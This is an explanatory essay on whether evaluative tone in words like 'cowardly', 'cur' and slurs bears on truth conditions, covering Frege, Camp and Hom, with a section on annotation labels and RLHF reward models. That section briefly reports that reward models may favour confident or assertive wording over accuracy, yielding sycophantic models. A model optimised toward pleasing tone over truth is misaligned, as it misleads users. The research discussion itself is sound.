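# Separating evaluative tone from truth-conditional content in language, annotation and reward data

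## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Words such as "cowardly", "rude" and "cruel" seem both to describe a thing and to evaluate it, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. The question also matters to annotators, who label text under written instructions for language research and AI training, because they often meet such words. They might, for example, have to label the sentence "The minister's cowardly retreat killed the bill."

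A parliamentary record would show whether and when the minister withdrew her support, and whether the bill then failed. "Killed" is a figure of speech for a causal claim, roughly that the bill would have passed if she had held firm, and people could at least debate that claim using the voting figures. "Cowardly" is harder to settle. Part of it seems to be another factual claim, that the minister gave way out of fear for herself, which a colleague's diary could confirm or refute. But even if the diary confirmed it, a supporter might agree that she was afraid of losing her seat and still think she was right to withdraw. He would accept every fact a researcher could find in an archive but refuse to endorse the verdict. It would remain unclear whether he thought the sentence was false, or accepted it as true and objected only to the wording.

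The usual way to make this question precise is to use truth conditions. The truth-conditional content of a sentence is the part of its meaning that determines when the sentence is true. If the verdict is part of that content, the supporter has to deny that the sentence is true. Otherwise, the sentence can be true even though nobody has reason to think less of the minister. For a single word, the matching notion is its extension, the set of things the word correctly applies to. The question is then whether the verdict helps determine which retreats are in the extension of "cowardly" or whether the description alone determines this. The German logician Gottlob Frege held that saying "cur" instead of "dog" changes only what he called the tone of a sentence, not whether it is true. It is much less clear whether "cowardly" works the same way.

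### Thick and thin terms

Philosophers call "cowardly" a thick term, a word that both evaluates and describes. A thin term, such as "good", "wrong" or "ought", evaluates but has little descriptive content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "bad" with "selfish". Calling an act bad implies almost nothing about what the act was like, whereas an act is selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some significant degree. Similarly, a minister who drops a bill in return for a bribe behaves badly, but bribery is not cowardice. Thick terms also occur outside ethics, as with "gullible", "shrewd" and "gaudy". The label comes from Bernard Williams, who in 1985 described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world", meaning that they typically indicate a reason to act and that their correct use depends on how things are. R.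 M. Hare had made much the same distinction in 1952, between "primarily" and "secondarily" evaluative words.

A definition of "evaluative" should leave open whether an evaluation can bear on truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* distinguishes a strong and a weak way of contrasting evaluation with description. On the strong version, descriptive words express beliefs and pick out facts, while evaluative words express attitudes or instructions and cannot pick out facts. On the weak version, evaluative words are those that people use to commend, condemn or instruct, descriptive words are the rest, and an evaluation may or may not also be a fact. The weak version is the better starting point, because the strong one rules out in advance that the verdict in "cowardly" could bear on truth. The weak version does not give a sharp border, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia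 of Philosophy, following Frank Jackson, suggests that neutral terms probably can't mark the border much better than a long list of words that people would generally count as descriptive, and a word such as "honest" may not fall clearly on either side.

Much of the argument depends on whether thick terms have neutral counterparts, which are non-evaluative expressions that apply to exactly the same things. For "cowardly", a first attempt might be "done out of fear", but that is too broad, because we don't call people cowards for running out of a burning building in fear. "Done out of more fear than the danger warranted" comes closer, but "warranted" is itself evaluative. Hare granted that languages rarely have a ready neutral word for a thick term, but he thought such expressions were possible because a speaker can put "rude" in scare quotes, or say it in a certain tone of voice, and mean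 only the description.

### Evaluation, emotion and subjectivity

Work on language data has often failed to distinguish evaluative content, emotional tone and subjectivity. Evaluative content presents something as good or bad in some way. Emotional tone is the feeling that a speaker shows or reports. This is narrower than Frege's notion of tone, which need not involve feeling. Subjectivity is dependence on the speaker's own viewpoint, and researchers traditionally explain it through "private states", which are mental states that no outsider can observe or verify.

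Evaluation, emotion and dependence on the speaker's viewpoint can each occur without the others. A parliamentary lawyer who remarks flatly that the bill was badly drafted evaluates it without showing feeling. "I felt nervous all through the vote" reports a feeling but doesn't judge anything. "She will probably bring it back in the spring" is a guess, so it depends on the speaker's viewpoint, but it expresses no praise, blame or particular emotion. Bad news is distinct from all three. "The bill fell by twelve votes" may be dreadful for the people who needed the bill, but the writer is not evaluating anything.

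Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, found fifteen such concepts in use across 227 papers, most of them from research on language technology. They define stance, a writer's position for or against some target, by evaluative alignment rather than emotional tone, and they note that a document can contain negative sentiment while its stance is positive. An angry speech in favour of a bill is one example. They also point out that an opinion may carry no sentiment at all, citing "Bin Laden is hiding in Pakistan" from the earlier literature. Combining these concepts causes practical problems. *Sentiment analysis* usually means the automatic detection of positive and negative attitudes in text, but *Sentiment Analysis in the News* (2013) reports that using the term to cover support, liking, criticism and even good or bad news did not help clarify what people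 labelling newspaper articles were supposed to do.

Different annotation guidelines can classify the same sentence in opposite ways. Antici, Galassi and colleagues (2023), in *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles*, had seven annotators sort 1,049 news sentences into subjective and objective. Their guidelines count a sentence as subjective if personal feelings, tastes or opinions influence its content, but they count an author's plain report of her own emotions as objective, because she is the most reliable source on them. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) contains a different rule, based on a linguistic framework called Appraisal Theory. Under that rule, a text is "evaluative" if it expresses an emotion, a judgment of people or behaviour, or an assessment of the quality of things. "I felt nervous all through the vote" is therefore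 objective under the first guidelines and evaluative under the second. The word "cowardly" makes the minister sentence subjective under the first and evaluative under the second. In both schemes, though, the label covers the whole sentence and doesn't record the fact that a bill failed.

### Three tests

Philosophers and linguists have tests for whether a piece of meaning is truth-conditional. The simplest is substitution, which means replacing the loaded word with a neutral one and checking whether the truth value could change. "Shaq is tall but agile" suggests that agility is surprising in someone so tall, and "Shaq is tall and agile" does not, but by wide agreement the two sentences are true in all the same circumstances. The suggestion of surprise is therefore not part of the truth-conditional content. The test gives such a clear result only when a good substitute exists. If "The minister's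 fearful retreat killed the bill" is true in some case where the version with "cowardly" is false, the evaluation may have made the difference, or "fearful" may just have been the wrong substitute.

An implication projects if it survives when a speaker negates the sentence, turns it into a question or puts it after "if". Ordinary truth-conditional content does not project. Someone who says "The retreat was not cowardly" does not claim that the minister gave way out of fear. Evaluations seem to behave differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with "chaste". People who see nothing good in sexual restraint are reluctant to say not only "Isolde is chaste" but also "Isolde isn't chaste" and "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan". Neither of the last two sentences entails that Isolde is chaste, so neither would praise her if the praise were ordinary truth-conditional content.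 People's reluctance to say them suggests that both still imply approval of chastity in general, though not of Isolde in particular.

The test is easy to misapply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) recommends trying several constructions, because some implications survive one and vanish under another. "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, while "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not. The position of the adjective in the minister sentence also matters. A speaker who uses a phrase like "the minister's cowardly retreat" normally takes it for granted that there was such a retreat. "The minister's cowardly retreat did not kill the bill" therefore preserves the retreat, the fear and the verdict alike, so it cannot show whether the verdict behaves differently from the other two. Testing the adjective requires moving it out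 of that phrase, as in "The retreat was not cowardly."

An implication is cancellable if a speaker can withdraw it without contradicting herself. A woman who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" implies that she is not coming, but she can consistently add that she might get away early. By contrast, most people hear a clash in "That was rude, but I am not saying anything negative about it," and early experiments support this. But other kinds of implication are just as hard to withdraw, so the clash does not show that the negative evaluation is part of what makes "rude" true of something.

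Three of these other kinds have names. A conversational implicature is something a speaker means by saying something else, and the hearer has to work it out from the context, as in the example of the work and the party. A conventional implicature comes from the meaning of a particular word or construction but, on the usual account, does not affect whether the sentence is true. The standard example is the contrast implied by "but". A presupposition is information that a speaker marks as taken for granted. Anyone who says "China has stopped stockpiling metals" takes it for granted that China used to stockpile them. The table lists these three alongside entailment, where one sentence cannot be true unless another is.

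| Kind of implication | Does it survive "not" and "if"? | Can a speaker withdraw it from a plain assertion? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | No | No |
| Presupposition | Usually | No |
| Conventional implicature | Usually | No |
| Conversational implicature | Mostly not | Yes |

These are typical patterns, and the categories overlap. One reference work lists "know" and "stop" as triggers of presupposition, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists them as triggers of conventional implicature. P. F. Strawson argued that when a presupposition fails, the sentence can be neither true nor false. If the verdict in "cowardly" is a presupposition of that sort, the minister's supporter has a third option besides calling the sentence true or false.

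### Labels, preference pairs and reward models

In annotation, people or models label text according to written guidelines. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a judgment of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such judgments to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the scores to train another model. The standard method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, assumes that if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, a judge prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A lead of one point means a probability of about 73 per cent, whatever the reason for the lead. Suppose one answer reports that the bill failed after the minister withdrew her support, another speaks of her cowardly retreat, and the judge picks the first. The judge may have seen no evidence of cowardice,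 or may simply dislike the tone, but the pair records only the choice. The score, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, reflects whatever aspects of the answer the judge used. Those may not include truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even in a wrong answer, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) raises the possibility that reward models favour assertive wording, sentiment or fewer hedges regardless of accuracy. Developers who want a truthful model may therefore get one that merely has a pleasing manner. A label that combines tone and content can cause a similar problem in annotation, since a fact-checker who sees only "subjective" beside the sentence about the minister may skip a claim about a vote that she could have looked up.

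### Four views

Philosophers have taken four main positions on how evaluation relates to description in such words. Some of these are compatible, because one can hold that evaluation and description are separable and also that both affect whether a sentence is true.

Frege held that a loaded word can differ from its neutral counterpart in tone alone, so choosing one over the other does not change the thought a sentence expresses, or therefore its truth value. Separabilists hold that a thick term such as "rude" combines a description and an evaluation that are distinct components, at least in principle. Inseparabilists hold that its meaning is a single fusion that cannot be divided into descriptive and evaluative parts. On the pragmatic view, which Pekka Väyrynen has developed in detail, the overall verdict that goes with such a word is not part of its meaning, and speakers convey it as a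 background implication that arises in conversation.

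## Frege's view: tone leaves the thought unchanged

Frege, a logician, wanted to know which parts of a sentence logic can ignore. *Sense and Reference* (1948), the English translation of his 1892 essay, starts with names. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in sense, the way each presents the planet. Someone who does not know that they are the same planet might accept "The sun lights the morning star" and reject "The sun lights the evening star", so the two sentences express different thoughts. Frege uses "thought" to mean the content of a declarative sentence, which many people can grasp and which is normally true or false, rather than an event in somebody's head.

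Frege distinguished a word's sense from the images and feelings it arouses in a particular person. He compared referent, sense and private idea to what is involved in looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon stands for the referent. The image inside the telescope stands for the sense, because it depends on where the telescope is but several observers can use it. The image on each observer's retina stands for the private idea. Frege put tone, or "colouring", on the level of private ideas. He said that poetry and eloquence try to give tone to the sense, and that hearers have to supply it themselves from the speaker's hints. He also held that "although" has no sense and only throws a certain light on the clause it introduces. He compared a badly chosen "although", which leaves the truth value unchanged, to a sad song sung in a lively way. He thought the same of "but" and "yet".

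Frege's "cur" example comes from his "Logic" of 1897, which he never published. Sander (2023) retranslated the passage in *Towards a Fregean psycholinguistics* because he found the standard English version unfaithful in places. Frege compares "This dog howled the whole night" with "This cur howled the whole night" and claims that we learn exactly as much from one as from the other. "Cur" has a closer link with displeasure, so the hearer takes it as a hint to picture a scruffy dog. That picture may be very unfair to the dog, but this does not make the sentence false. The speaker also expresses disdain, but Frege does not count the disdain as part of the thought.

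Frege also considered the objection that "cur" might add a second thought, about the speaker's low opinion of the dog. Speidel's *Représentation, coloration et éclairage dans la philosophie du langage de Gottlob Frege* sets out Frege's answer. Suppose the dog did howl, and someone who feels no contempt for it says "This cur howled the whole night." If the sentence expressed both thoughts, the one about contempt would be false, and so would the whole sentence. Frege thought we would still accept it as correct. He concluded that we have to distinguish the thoughts a speaker expresses from those she leads others to believe without expressing them.

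His other examples have little to do with insults. A poet can choose between "walk", "stroll" and "saunter" to steer the hearer's imagination without changing the thought. In *Thoughts* (1918) he adds "regrettably" and "fortunately", and he notes that "Alfred has still not come" hints that somebody expects Alfred. A sentence in the active voice and its passive version also express the same thought. In *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege argues that if the active form contained even slightly more of a thought than the passive, we would have to check each case before moving from the passive to the active, which we never have to do. The same collection includes his 1906 definition of tone as whatever belongs to the content of a sentence besides the part that can be true or false. Because this definition is purely negative, it covers things as different as a conjunction,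 an insult and a grammatical voice.

### Sander's reconstruction

Frege never wrote a systematic account of tone. *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* (Sander, 2019) builds one from his scattered remarks, as four "laws of inertia".

The first law is that a speaker who hints at something by her choice of word has not asserted it. If she complains to a neighbour that the cur howled all night, she has asserted that the dog howled but nothing about its merits. The second law is that whether the hint is true makes no difference to whether the sentence is true. "Shaq is tall but agile" suggests that the combination is surprising, but the sentence is true as long as Shaq is both tall and agile.

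Frege does not state the third law, but it follows from the second. If two sentences differ only in tone, they are true in the same circumstances, so each follows from the other. For example, replacing "dog" with "cur" in a valid proof leaves the proof valid.

According to the fourth law, some tone communicates nothing. French speakers address a friend as "tu" and a stranger as "vous". Someone who says "tu" to an old friend for the twentieth time that evening is following the rules of French, not trying to tell him that they are close. The condition for using the word properly is part of its linguistic meaning, but she isn't using the word to communicate that condition. Sander therefore divides tone as follows.

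| Kind of tone | Does it add linguistic content? | Does the speaker communicate something by it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely aesthetic | No | No | Rhyme, rhythm |
| Hints | Yes | Yes | "but", "cur", "unfortunately" |
| Non-communicative | Yes | No | "tu" and "vous", "it is true that", double negation |

Evaluative words, if Frege's view covers them, belong with the hints.

### Is tone private?

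Many philosophers dismissed Frege's account because of an objection by Michael Dummett. Dummett took Frege to mean that a word's tone is its tendency to call up mental images. He found this implausible, since nobody could say which images distinguish "dead" from "deceased", or "and" from "but". Frege also held that two people can never compare their images exactly. Tone would then be a kind of meaning that is private in principle, which Dummett called a contradiction, because meaning is what language conveys from one person to another.

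Sander replies that Dummett relied on the wrong passages. Frege's remarks about images that nobody can compare mostly concern poetry, and he had an extremely subjective theory of art, in which the real artwork is a structure of ideas inside each person. He explained "but" as giving a hint, without mentioning images, as Dummett noticed. In 1918 he wrote that the extra component of a sentence *often* acts on the hearer's feelings, which suggests that it does not always. Frege also thought that "horse" calls up a private picture in each hearer, yet nobody concludes that the meaning of "horse" is private. Common usage, which is public, links "cur" to the picture of a scruffy dog.

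Frege does bring in images when he discusses "cur" itself. In his later paper Sander accepts them and argues that private states can explain public effects. One hearer of "cur" may think of an ugly dog from the internet and another of a surly dog in a Landseer painting, but both may end up disliking the animal. Sander borrows a comparison from Simon Blackburn, in which an estate agent recommends a house just by mentioning its south-facing windows. This works because buyers normally want such windows, and the agent does not need to know how wanting feels from the inside. Sander also suggests that the images might be useful to a speaker, because voicing contempt for a dog rarely makes anyone else share it, but getting people to picture a revolting dog might. He grants that Frege may have been wrong about how the German word, *Köter*, actually affects hearers.

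This answers the charge of contradiction, but it is less clear that images explain much about "cur". A hearer who pictures a charming mongrel still recognises an insult, whereas a buyer who dislikes sunlight hears no recommendation in "south-facing". This difference suggests that the disdain in "cur" depends on a convention about the word, and Sander notes that Frege himself said the disdain seems to lie in the word.

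### Tone, implicature and expressives

If convention attaches the disdain to "cur", tone looks much like what Paul Grice later called conventional implicature, and many scholars treat the two as one. Sander thinks they only overlap, because a speaker communicates an implicature and some tone is not communicated. The linguist Laurence Horn disagrees, holding that a speaker who says "Tu es soûl" ("You're drunk") communicates that the hearer is male and that she has a certain social relationship with him. Sander thinks these are conditions for the sentence to be appropriate, and that it would be odd to say she was telling the man his own sex. He admits that Horn would be right under looser meanings of "communicate". The dispute matters little for "cur", which Sander is willing to count as both tone and implicature.

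Christopher Potts's 2005 theory differs more sharply from Frege's. Potts separates a sentence's "at-issue" content, roughly its main truth-conditional point, from content that accompanies it. In "That bastard Conner got promoted", the at-issue content is that Conner got promoted, and the speaker's attitude toward him accompanies it. Sander illustrates that a hearer who likes Conner cannot naturally answer "That's not true, Conner is not a bastard", but can object with "Wait a minute, Conner is not a bastard." So far this agrees with Frege, since a flat denial of the sentence would not deny the insult.

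But Potts's logic assumes that no single word contributes both kinds of content. "Damn" fits this rule because it adds only an attitude, but "cur" has to supply both the contempt and the information that the animal is a dog, without which the sentence has no subject. Potts concentrated on words such as "damn" and on added clauses, and his system has no place for Frege's best-known example. The rule is an assumption of his theory, so "cur" is as much a problem for the rule as for Frege.

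Speidel finds a similar division in Frege's own metaphors. Words that "illuminate" a sentence, such as "regrettably", have no sense, and deleting them leaves a complete thought. "Coloured" words, such as "cur", have a sense, and a writer who wants to remove the tone has to replace them with a neutral word. "But" is hard to place in either group, because a writer who deletes it from "Hans and Gretel were beautiful but poor" has to put "and" in its place.

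Potts also groups "damn" with clauses like the one in "Ames, who stole from the FBI, is now behind bars", because both kinds of content tend to remain in force when the sentence is negated or placed under "if". On Frege's account, the sentence about Ames expresses two thoughts and is false if either is false. If Frege is right, content can remain in force in this way and still affect whether the sentence is true, so a verdict that survives negation would not necessarily be tone.

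### Does "cur" mean only "dog"?

Frege held that some sentences express a second thought, which he did not count as tone. He thought "Bebel mistakenly supposes that the return of Alsace-Lorraine would appease France" expresses one thought about what Bebel believes and another that the belief is false. In German, the single verb *wähnen* means "mistakenly suppose". Speidel asks why "This cur howled the whole night" should not also express two thoughts, that the dog howled and that it is detestable. Frege's case of the speaker without contempt doesn't settle this, because the proposed second thought is about the dog, and she may be wrong about the dog whatever she feels. Frege did say that an unfair picture of the dog leaves the sentence true, but that is a judgment about the example, and a critic can reject it.

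Frege's horse example looks weaker. He claimed in 1918 that it makes no difference to the thought whether one says *Pferd*, *Roß*, *Gaul* or *Mähre*. Speidel checked these words in a German dictionary from 2003, which defines *Pferd* as the general word for a horse, *Roß* as a noble horse, *Gaul* as a bad one, and *Mähre* as an emaciated and often old horse that is no longer any use. These words have different extensions, so "There is a *Roß* in the stable" can be false when "There is a *Pferd* in the stable" is true. Usage may have shifted since Frege's day, however. He allowed for such changes, writing in 1897 that constant use can turn a thought that an expression merely suggests into one that it asserts. A word could therefore differ from another only in tone at first and later differ in sense, so we can't assume in advance which kind of difference separates "cur" from "dog".

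Frege had a test for doubtful cases, which he tried on this sentence: Napoleon, who saw that his right flank was in danger, personally led his guards into the attack. The sentence suggests that Napoleon led the attack because he saw the danger. Frege asks whether the sentence would be false if Napoleon had already decided to do so before he noticed the danger. He thinks most people would say no, and if so, the suggestion is not part of the sense. He adds in a footnote that the question can matter for deciding whether someone has lied or committed perjury. The test depends on people agreeing about the imagined case, and they may well disagree with Frege about *Roß*.

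### Belief reports

Even if "cur" and "dog" apply to the same animals, Frege has trouble with reports of what people believe. He held that in "Anna believes that dogs are adorable" the words after "that" refer to what is ordinarily their sense. We can therefore replace a word there only with one that has the same sense, which is why "evening star" cannot always stand in for "morning star". But he also held that "cur" and "dog" have the same sense. It follows that "Anna believes that curs are adorable" is true whenever the report about dogs is, which sounds wrong. Sander points out that Frege apparently has to give up one of these two claims, but leaves the problem open.

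A defender of Frege could say that the contempt belongs to the speaker who reports the belief. Sander observes that hearers of "B believes that the cur was howling the whole night" can attribute the attitude either to B or to the speaker. A man who loathes dogs might then report Anna's belief correctly but in nasty words. His report would sound false only to people who attributed the contempt to Anna.

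This defence does not work for "but". Sander notes that a speaker who says "B believes that C is poor but honest" is committed to B seeing some contrast between being poor and being honest. If B sees none, the report seems to misdescribe his belief, yet Frege must still count it as true as long as B believes that C is poor and honest.

The problem also affects Frege's way of telling thoughts apart. In 1906 he proposed that two sentences express the same thought if anyone who accepts one as true must immediately accept the other. A dog lover may accept "A dog is howling" but hesitate to accept "A cur is howling". If her reluctance counts, the sentences express different thoughts. She could set aside her dislike of the wording, but only if she already knew which part of the sentence is mere wording, which is what the test was supposed to establish. Textor (2018) concludes that the test cannot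 be applied to natural-language sentences, because they convey evaluations and hints along with thoughts.

### Kaplan's "damn"

David Kaplan, who explored a theory of meaning as use in *The meaning of ouch and oops* (1999), challenged the claim about inference. He held that "Kaplan was promoted" follows from "That damn Kaplan was promoted", but not the reverse. Many people share this reaction. Someone who knows only that Kaplan was promoted seems to have no basis for calling him "that damn Kaplan". Sander thinks Frege would have rejected Kaplan's view as seriously mistaken, since a hearer learns no more from the sentence with "damn" than from the one without it.

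Frege and Kaplan disagree about what a valid inference has to preserve. If it only has to preserve truth, Frege is right. "That damn Kaplan was promoted" is true whenever "Kaplan was promoted" is, because "damn" displays contempt and a display of contempt is neither true nor false. Kaplan accepts this, but he wants to count an inference as invalid if its conclusion adds something that was not in the premises, and the contempt is new. His example is therefore compatible with Frege's claim that tone does not affect truth, but it shows that a speaker is not always free to replace one sentence with another that is true in exactly the same circumstances.

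### From "cur" to "wrong"

Some philosophers have tried to extend tone to moral language. *Can Frege's Farbung Help Explain the Meaning of Ethical Terms?* (2007) proposes that ethical terms, and evaluative words in general, belong with the variety of tone that Dummett called "expressives", which represent a speaker's sentiment. According to the paper, such an account must explain why moral judgments are specially connected with motivation, and it must avoid Moore's paradox, the oddity of sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it". Ethical terms must also have a public meaning and keep it in clauses that are not asserted, as in "If lying is wrong, she should apologise", whose speaker has not condemned lying.

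The last condition is especially hard to meet with Frege's notion of tone. The following argument is valid, and its validity depends on the word "wrong": lying is wrong; if lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong; therefore, getting your brother to lie is wrong. On Frege's view, tone never makes an argument valid, so "wrong" must have a sense as well. Deleting the word gives the same result, because "Lying is" can't be true or false, whereas "That damn Kaplan was promoted" is still a complete sentence without "damn".

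"Cur" is therefore a better model than "damn". Sander mentions hybrid expressivists, philosophers who typically use pejoratives like "cur" as their linguistic model and hold that someone who calls a thing "bad" expresses both a belief and a desire. To make this a case of Frege's tone, they would have to state the belief in words that carry no evaluation and apply to exactly the things that are bad. Frege could offer "dog" for "cur", but even "cowardly", which is far more descriptive than "bad", has no obvious neutral counterpart.

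## Whether slurs and other loaded words have neutral counterparts

Slurs seem more likely than "cowardly" to have neutral counterparts. A slur is an insulting word for members of a group, such as a race or religion, and there is usually a polite word for the same group. Below, "S" stands for a slur and "N" for the polite word paired with it. The identity thesis is that S and N apply to the same people and contribute the same thing to a sentence's truth conditions. On this view, "Isaiah is an S" is true whenever "Isaiah is an N" is true, and the contempt in S does not affect truth, just as Frege thought the contempt in "cur" did not.

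Philosophers who accept the thesis that slurs have neutral counterparts disagree about where the contempt comes from. Timothy Williamson treats it as a conventional implicature. He thinks that someone who uses an old insult for Germans to describe the writer Lessing falsely implies that Germans are cruel, but that the sentence is still true because Lessing was German. Foster (2024), in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, takes Williamson's view as the clearest example of the thesis. Luvell Anderson and Ernest Lepore hold instead that a slur means just what its neutral counterpart means, and that it offends people because its use is prohibited.

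### Bets, orders and a burning building

The best evidence for the identity thesis comes from cases in which something practical depends on the sentence. Camp (2014), in *The Semantics of Slurs*, imagines someone offering a bet that a firm will hire an S before it considers a white man. A decent person would refuse to bet in those words, but if somebody accepts, the winner depends only on whom the firm hires, not on whether the group deserves contempt. Similarly, if an employer tells his foreman to get two Ss to clear the yard, the foreman carries out the order by hiring two Ns. In Camp's last case, a racist outside a burning building shouts that there are 26 Ss inside, and rescuers who despise him still learn how many people they need to get out.

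The thesis also fits the way the insult projects out of negation. A person who answers "Isaiah is an S" with "Isaiah is not an S" contradicts the speaker but still seems to go along with the contempt. We should expect this if "not" applies only to the claim about group membership.

### What the thesis makes true

If a slur S has the same truth-conditional content as its neutral counterpart N, then sentences containing slurs can be true, which is an unwelcome consequence. Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, points out that "Every N is an S" would be necessarily true, because "Every N is an N" is. Anyone who denied a racist's assertion of that sentence would therefore be mistaken.

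Hom's main example is the writer James Baldwin, who told the interviewer Kenneth Clark in 1963 that he was not an S but a man. If S and N apply to the same people, Baldwin said something false about himself. Hom thinks it absurd to suppose that a leading writer on race in America was confused about his own race or about the meaning of S.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that Baldwin was rejecting the word. Similarly, someone who says "I'm not cold, I'm freezing" is cold but rejects "cold" as too weak. Hom answers that this explanation would also have to work for many sentences without "not". Baldwin went on to tell white Americans that if they thought he was an S, it meant they needed him, and he was surely not talking about their need for a word. "Institutions that treat Ns as Ss are racist" is also hard to read as a complaint about vocabulary, since it concerns how institutions treat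 people. Replacing S with N gives "Institutions that treat Ns as Ns are racist", which no longer expresses the criticism.

These examples show that S can contribute something that N does not. They are weaker evidence that "Isaiah is an S" is false when Isaiah is an N. Camp suggests that most people, if forced to say whether the sentence is true, would say yes but feel pressured into it. The philosopher Mark Richard explains that people resist because agreeing that the racist spoke truly seems to involve thinking as the racist does. A defender of neutral counterparts can reply that this is a good reason not to repeat or endorse the sentence, but not a reason to call it false.

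Belief reports are harder for defenders of the identity thesis, as they are for Frege. If the thesis is right and a teacher called Jane knows that some of her students are Ns, a bigot can truthfully report that she thinks some of them are Ss. Camp says that if she were Jane, she would deny the report as emphatically as possible, because it would misdescribe her state of mind. Hom's related puzzle is that "Ns are Ns" is trivial, while "Ns are Ss" seems to make a substantial claim. The ugly associations of S can't explain this difference by themselves, because "Ss are Ss" has the same associations and doesn't seem substantial.

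### A word that applies to nobody

Christopher Hom and Robert May avoid these results by making the derogation part of the truth conditions. On their account, calling someone an S means that he ought to be the target of negative moral evaluation because he is an N. Nobody deserves that, so S applies to nobody. "Isaiah is an S" is therefore false whatever group Isaiah belongs to, and what Baldwin said is true. Hom compares believing that Ns are Ss with believing that white horses are unicorns.

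The formula is deliberately general. Hom's 2008 formula was much longer and included particular kinds of discrimination and particular stereotypes. Jennifer Hornsby had already noticed a problem with any attempt to spell out such content. A short formula leaves out the differences between slurs for the same group, some of which are far more vicious than others, while a long one includes details that a bigot might reject and still use the word competently, for instance by saying that he hates Ss but not because of the usual stereotype. Hom replies that a theory of meaning has to abstract from some differences, and that people can use a word without knowing everything about its content, as they can use "water" without knowing any chemistry. He admits that extending this point from "water" to slurs would take a substantial argument.

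An empty extension also has odd consequences. In standard logic, it makes "Every S is a thief" true, just as "Every unicorn is a thief" is true. It also makes what the racist says outside the burning building false, even if exactly 26 Ns are inside. Rescuers could still infer the number from what he must believe, but the identity thesis explains more simply how they learn it.

Projection is a more direct problem. If the derogation were ordinary truth-conditional content, "Isaiah is not an S" should deny it and be harmless. Hom and May point to sentences where this seems right, such as "Isaiah is an N, but he's not an S". Where a negated slur still seems to derogate, they attribute the impression to the offence hearers take, not to the word's meaning. Cepollaro and Thommen (2019), in *What's wrong with the truth-conditional account of slurs*, apply three linguistic tests and conclude that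 speakers of the apparently harmless sentences are commenting on the word, not really using it. They also argue that offence cannot explain the impression of derogation, because slurs for fictional entities create it too. "Mudblood" is the insult in the Harry Potter books for witches and wizards with non-magical parents. "Hermione is not a mudblood" still sounds contemptuous of people with that background, although there are no such people to insult.

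Hom now explains more fully why negation does not make a slur harmless. To understand "Isaiah is not an S", a hearer has to think about Isaiah in terms of a racist classification, and adding "not" does not undo this. By using the classification, the speaker also suggests that it is an appropriate way to divide people up. Hom holds that a semantic theory need not explain every offence, since "bald" can offend without being a slur. But he describes the speaker's endorsement as a conversational implicature, and speakers can normally cancel those. In Camp's example, a speaker says that Ns are wonderful and then warns that "the S" will soon be running the accounts, which suggests that this implicature is very hard to cancel. Hom could still explain the remaining offence by the classification that the speaker forces on the hearer. Muehlebach (2021) thinks that Esa Díaz-León's version of Hom's view,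 which explains meaning through inference, handles several objections of the kind that Cepollaro and Thommen raise better.

### Camp's two acts

Camp agrees with the identity thesis that a slur S and its neutral counterpart N apply to the same people, but she thinks a speaker who uses S performs two coordinated acts. The speaker classifies someone as an N, which is the truth-conditional part. The speaker also commits to the appropriateness of a derogating perspective on Ns, which treats them as sharing a nature that sets them apart. This perspective can include stereotypes and feelings, so no single statement captures it.

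Camp considers whether the perspective could just be a presupposition. In "If John is a father, then his children don't live very close by", the speaker does not assume that John has children, because the "if" clause only supposes it. Similarly, someone can call John a saint but add that he will crush the bastard if John ever betrays him, without thinking badly of John now. By contrast, "If the new hire is an N, they'll regret hiring an S" commits the speaker to contempt for Ns whoever gets the job. People also shout slurs at strangers who obviously reject the perspective, so they are not always treating it as shared background.

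Camp also denies that the perspective is a conventional implicature, because it does not always belong to the speaker. In "John thinks the Ss will have taken over the neighbourhood, but I think it's great that we have such a vibrant community", the contempt is John's. Negation can also apply to the perspective. If everybody knows that a man is an N, and he says "I am an N, not an S", his hearers realise that he can't be denying his group membership, so they take him to reject the perspective as a way of thinking about him. Camp can therefore make sense of Baldwin's remark without supposing that he was confused. But she notes that such a denial may leave the perspective in place for everyone else in the group, and she thinks "There are no Ss; there are only Ns" is usually more effective.

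This flexibility makes the account hard to test. Camp admits that it gives few definite predictions unless we know a lot about the conversation, because context determines which act is more prominent. She seeks direct evidence of a separate act in a speaker's ability to interrupt herself after a slur and insist "that's right, that's what I'm saying she is". But a speaker can do the same after calling a dispute over pensions a "battle", and Camp doubts that "battle" involves two acts. The interruption seems to show only that the speaker stands by a loaded description.

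Flinn, in *Slurs and the Fact/Value Divide*, argues that a slur performs a single act of derogatory reference, rather than separate acts of reference and derogation. If the derogation were separate, a speaker could presumably state it openly and cause just as much offence. But "Isaiah is an N, and Ns are contemptible" is generally less offensive than the slur. Flinn concedes that this objection is not decisive, since her opponents might attribute the extra offence to something other than meaning.

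### "Chick flick" and "romantic comedy"

Most of these accounts start from N and add something bad to it. Foster rejects this approach and argues that slurs belong to a much larger family of derogatory words for groups and categories, which includes "boomer", "dad joke", "gas guzzler" and "chick flick". "Chick flick", a dismissive term for films that supposedly appeal to women, does not apply to the same films as "romantic comedy", though speakers readily pair the two. Many people called the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters*, which starred women, a chick flick, but it is an action comedy and presumably nobody called it a romantic comedy. Conversely, *Silver Linings Playbook* is a romantic comedy that speakers may deny is a chick flick.

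| Film | Romantic comedy? | Chick flick, according to some speakers? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretty Woman* | Yes | Yes |
| *Silver Linings Playbook* | Yes | No |
| *Ghostbusters* (2016) | No | Yes |

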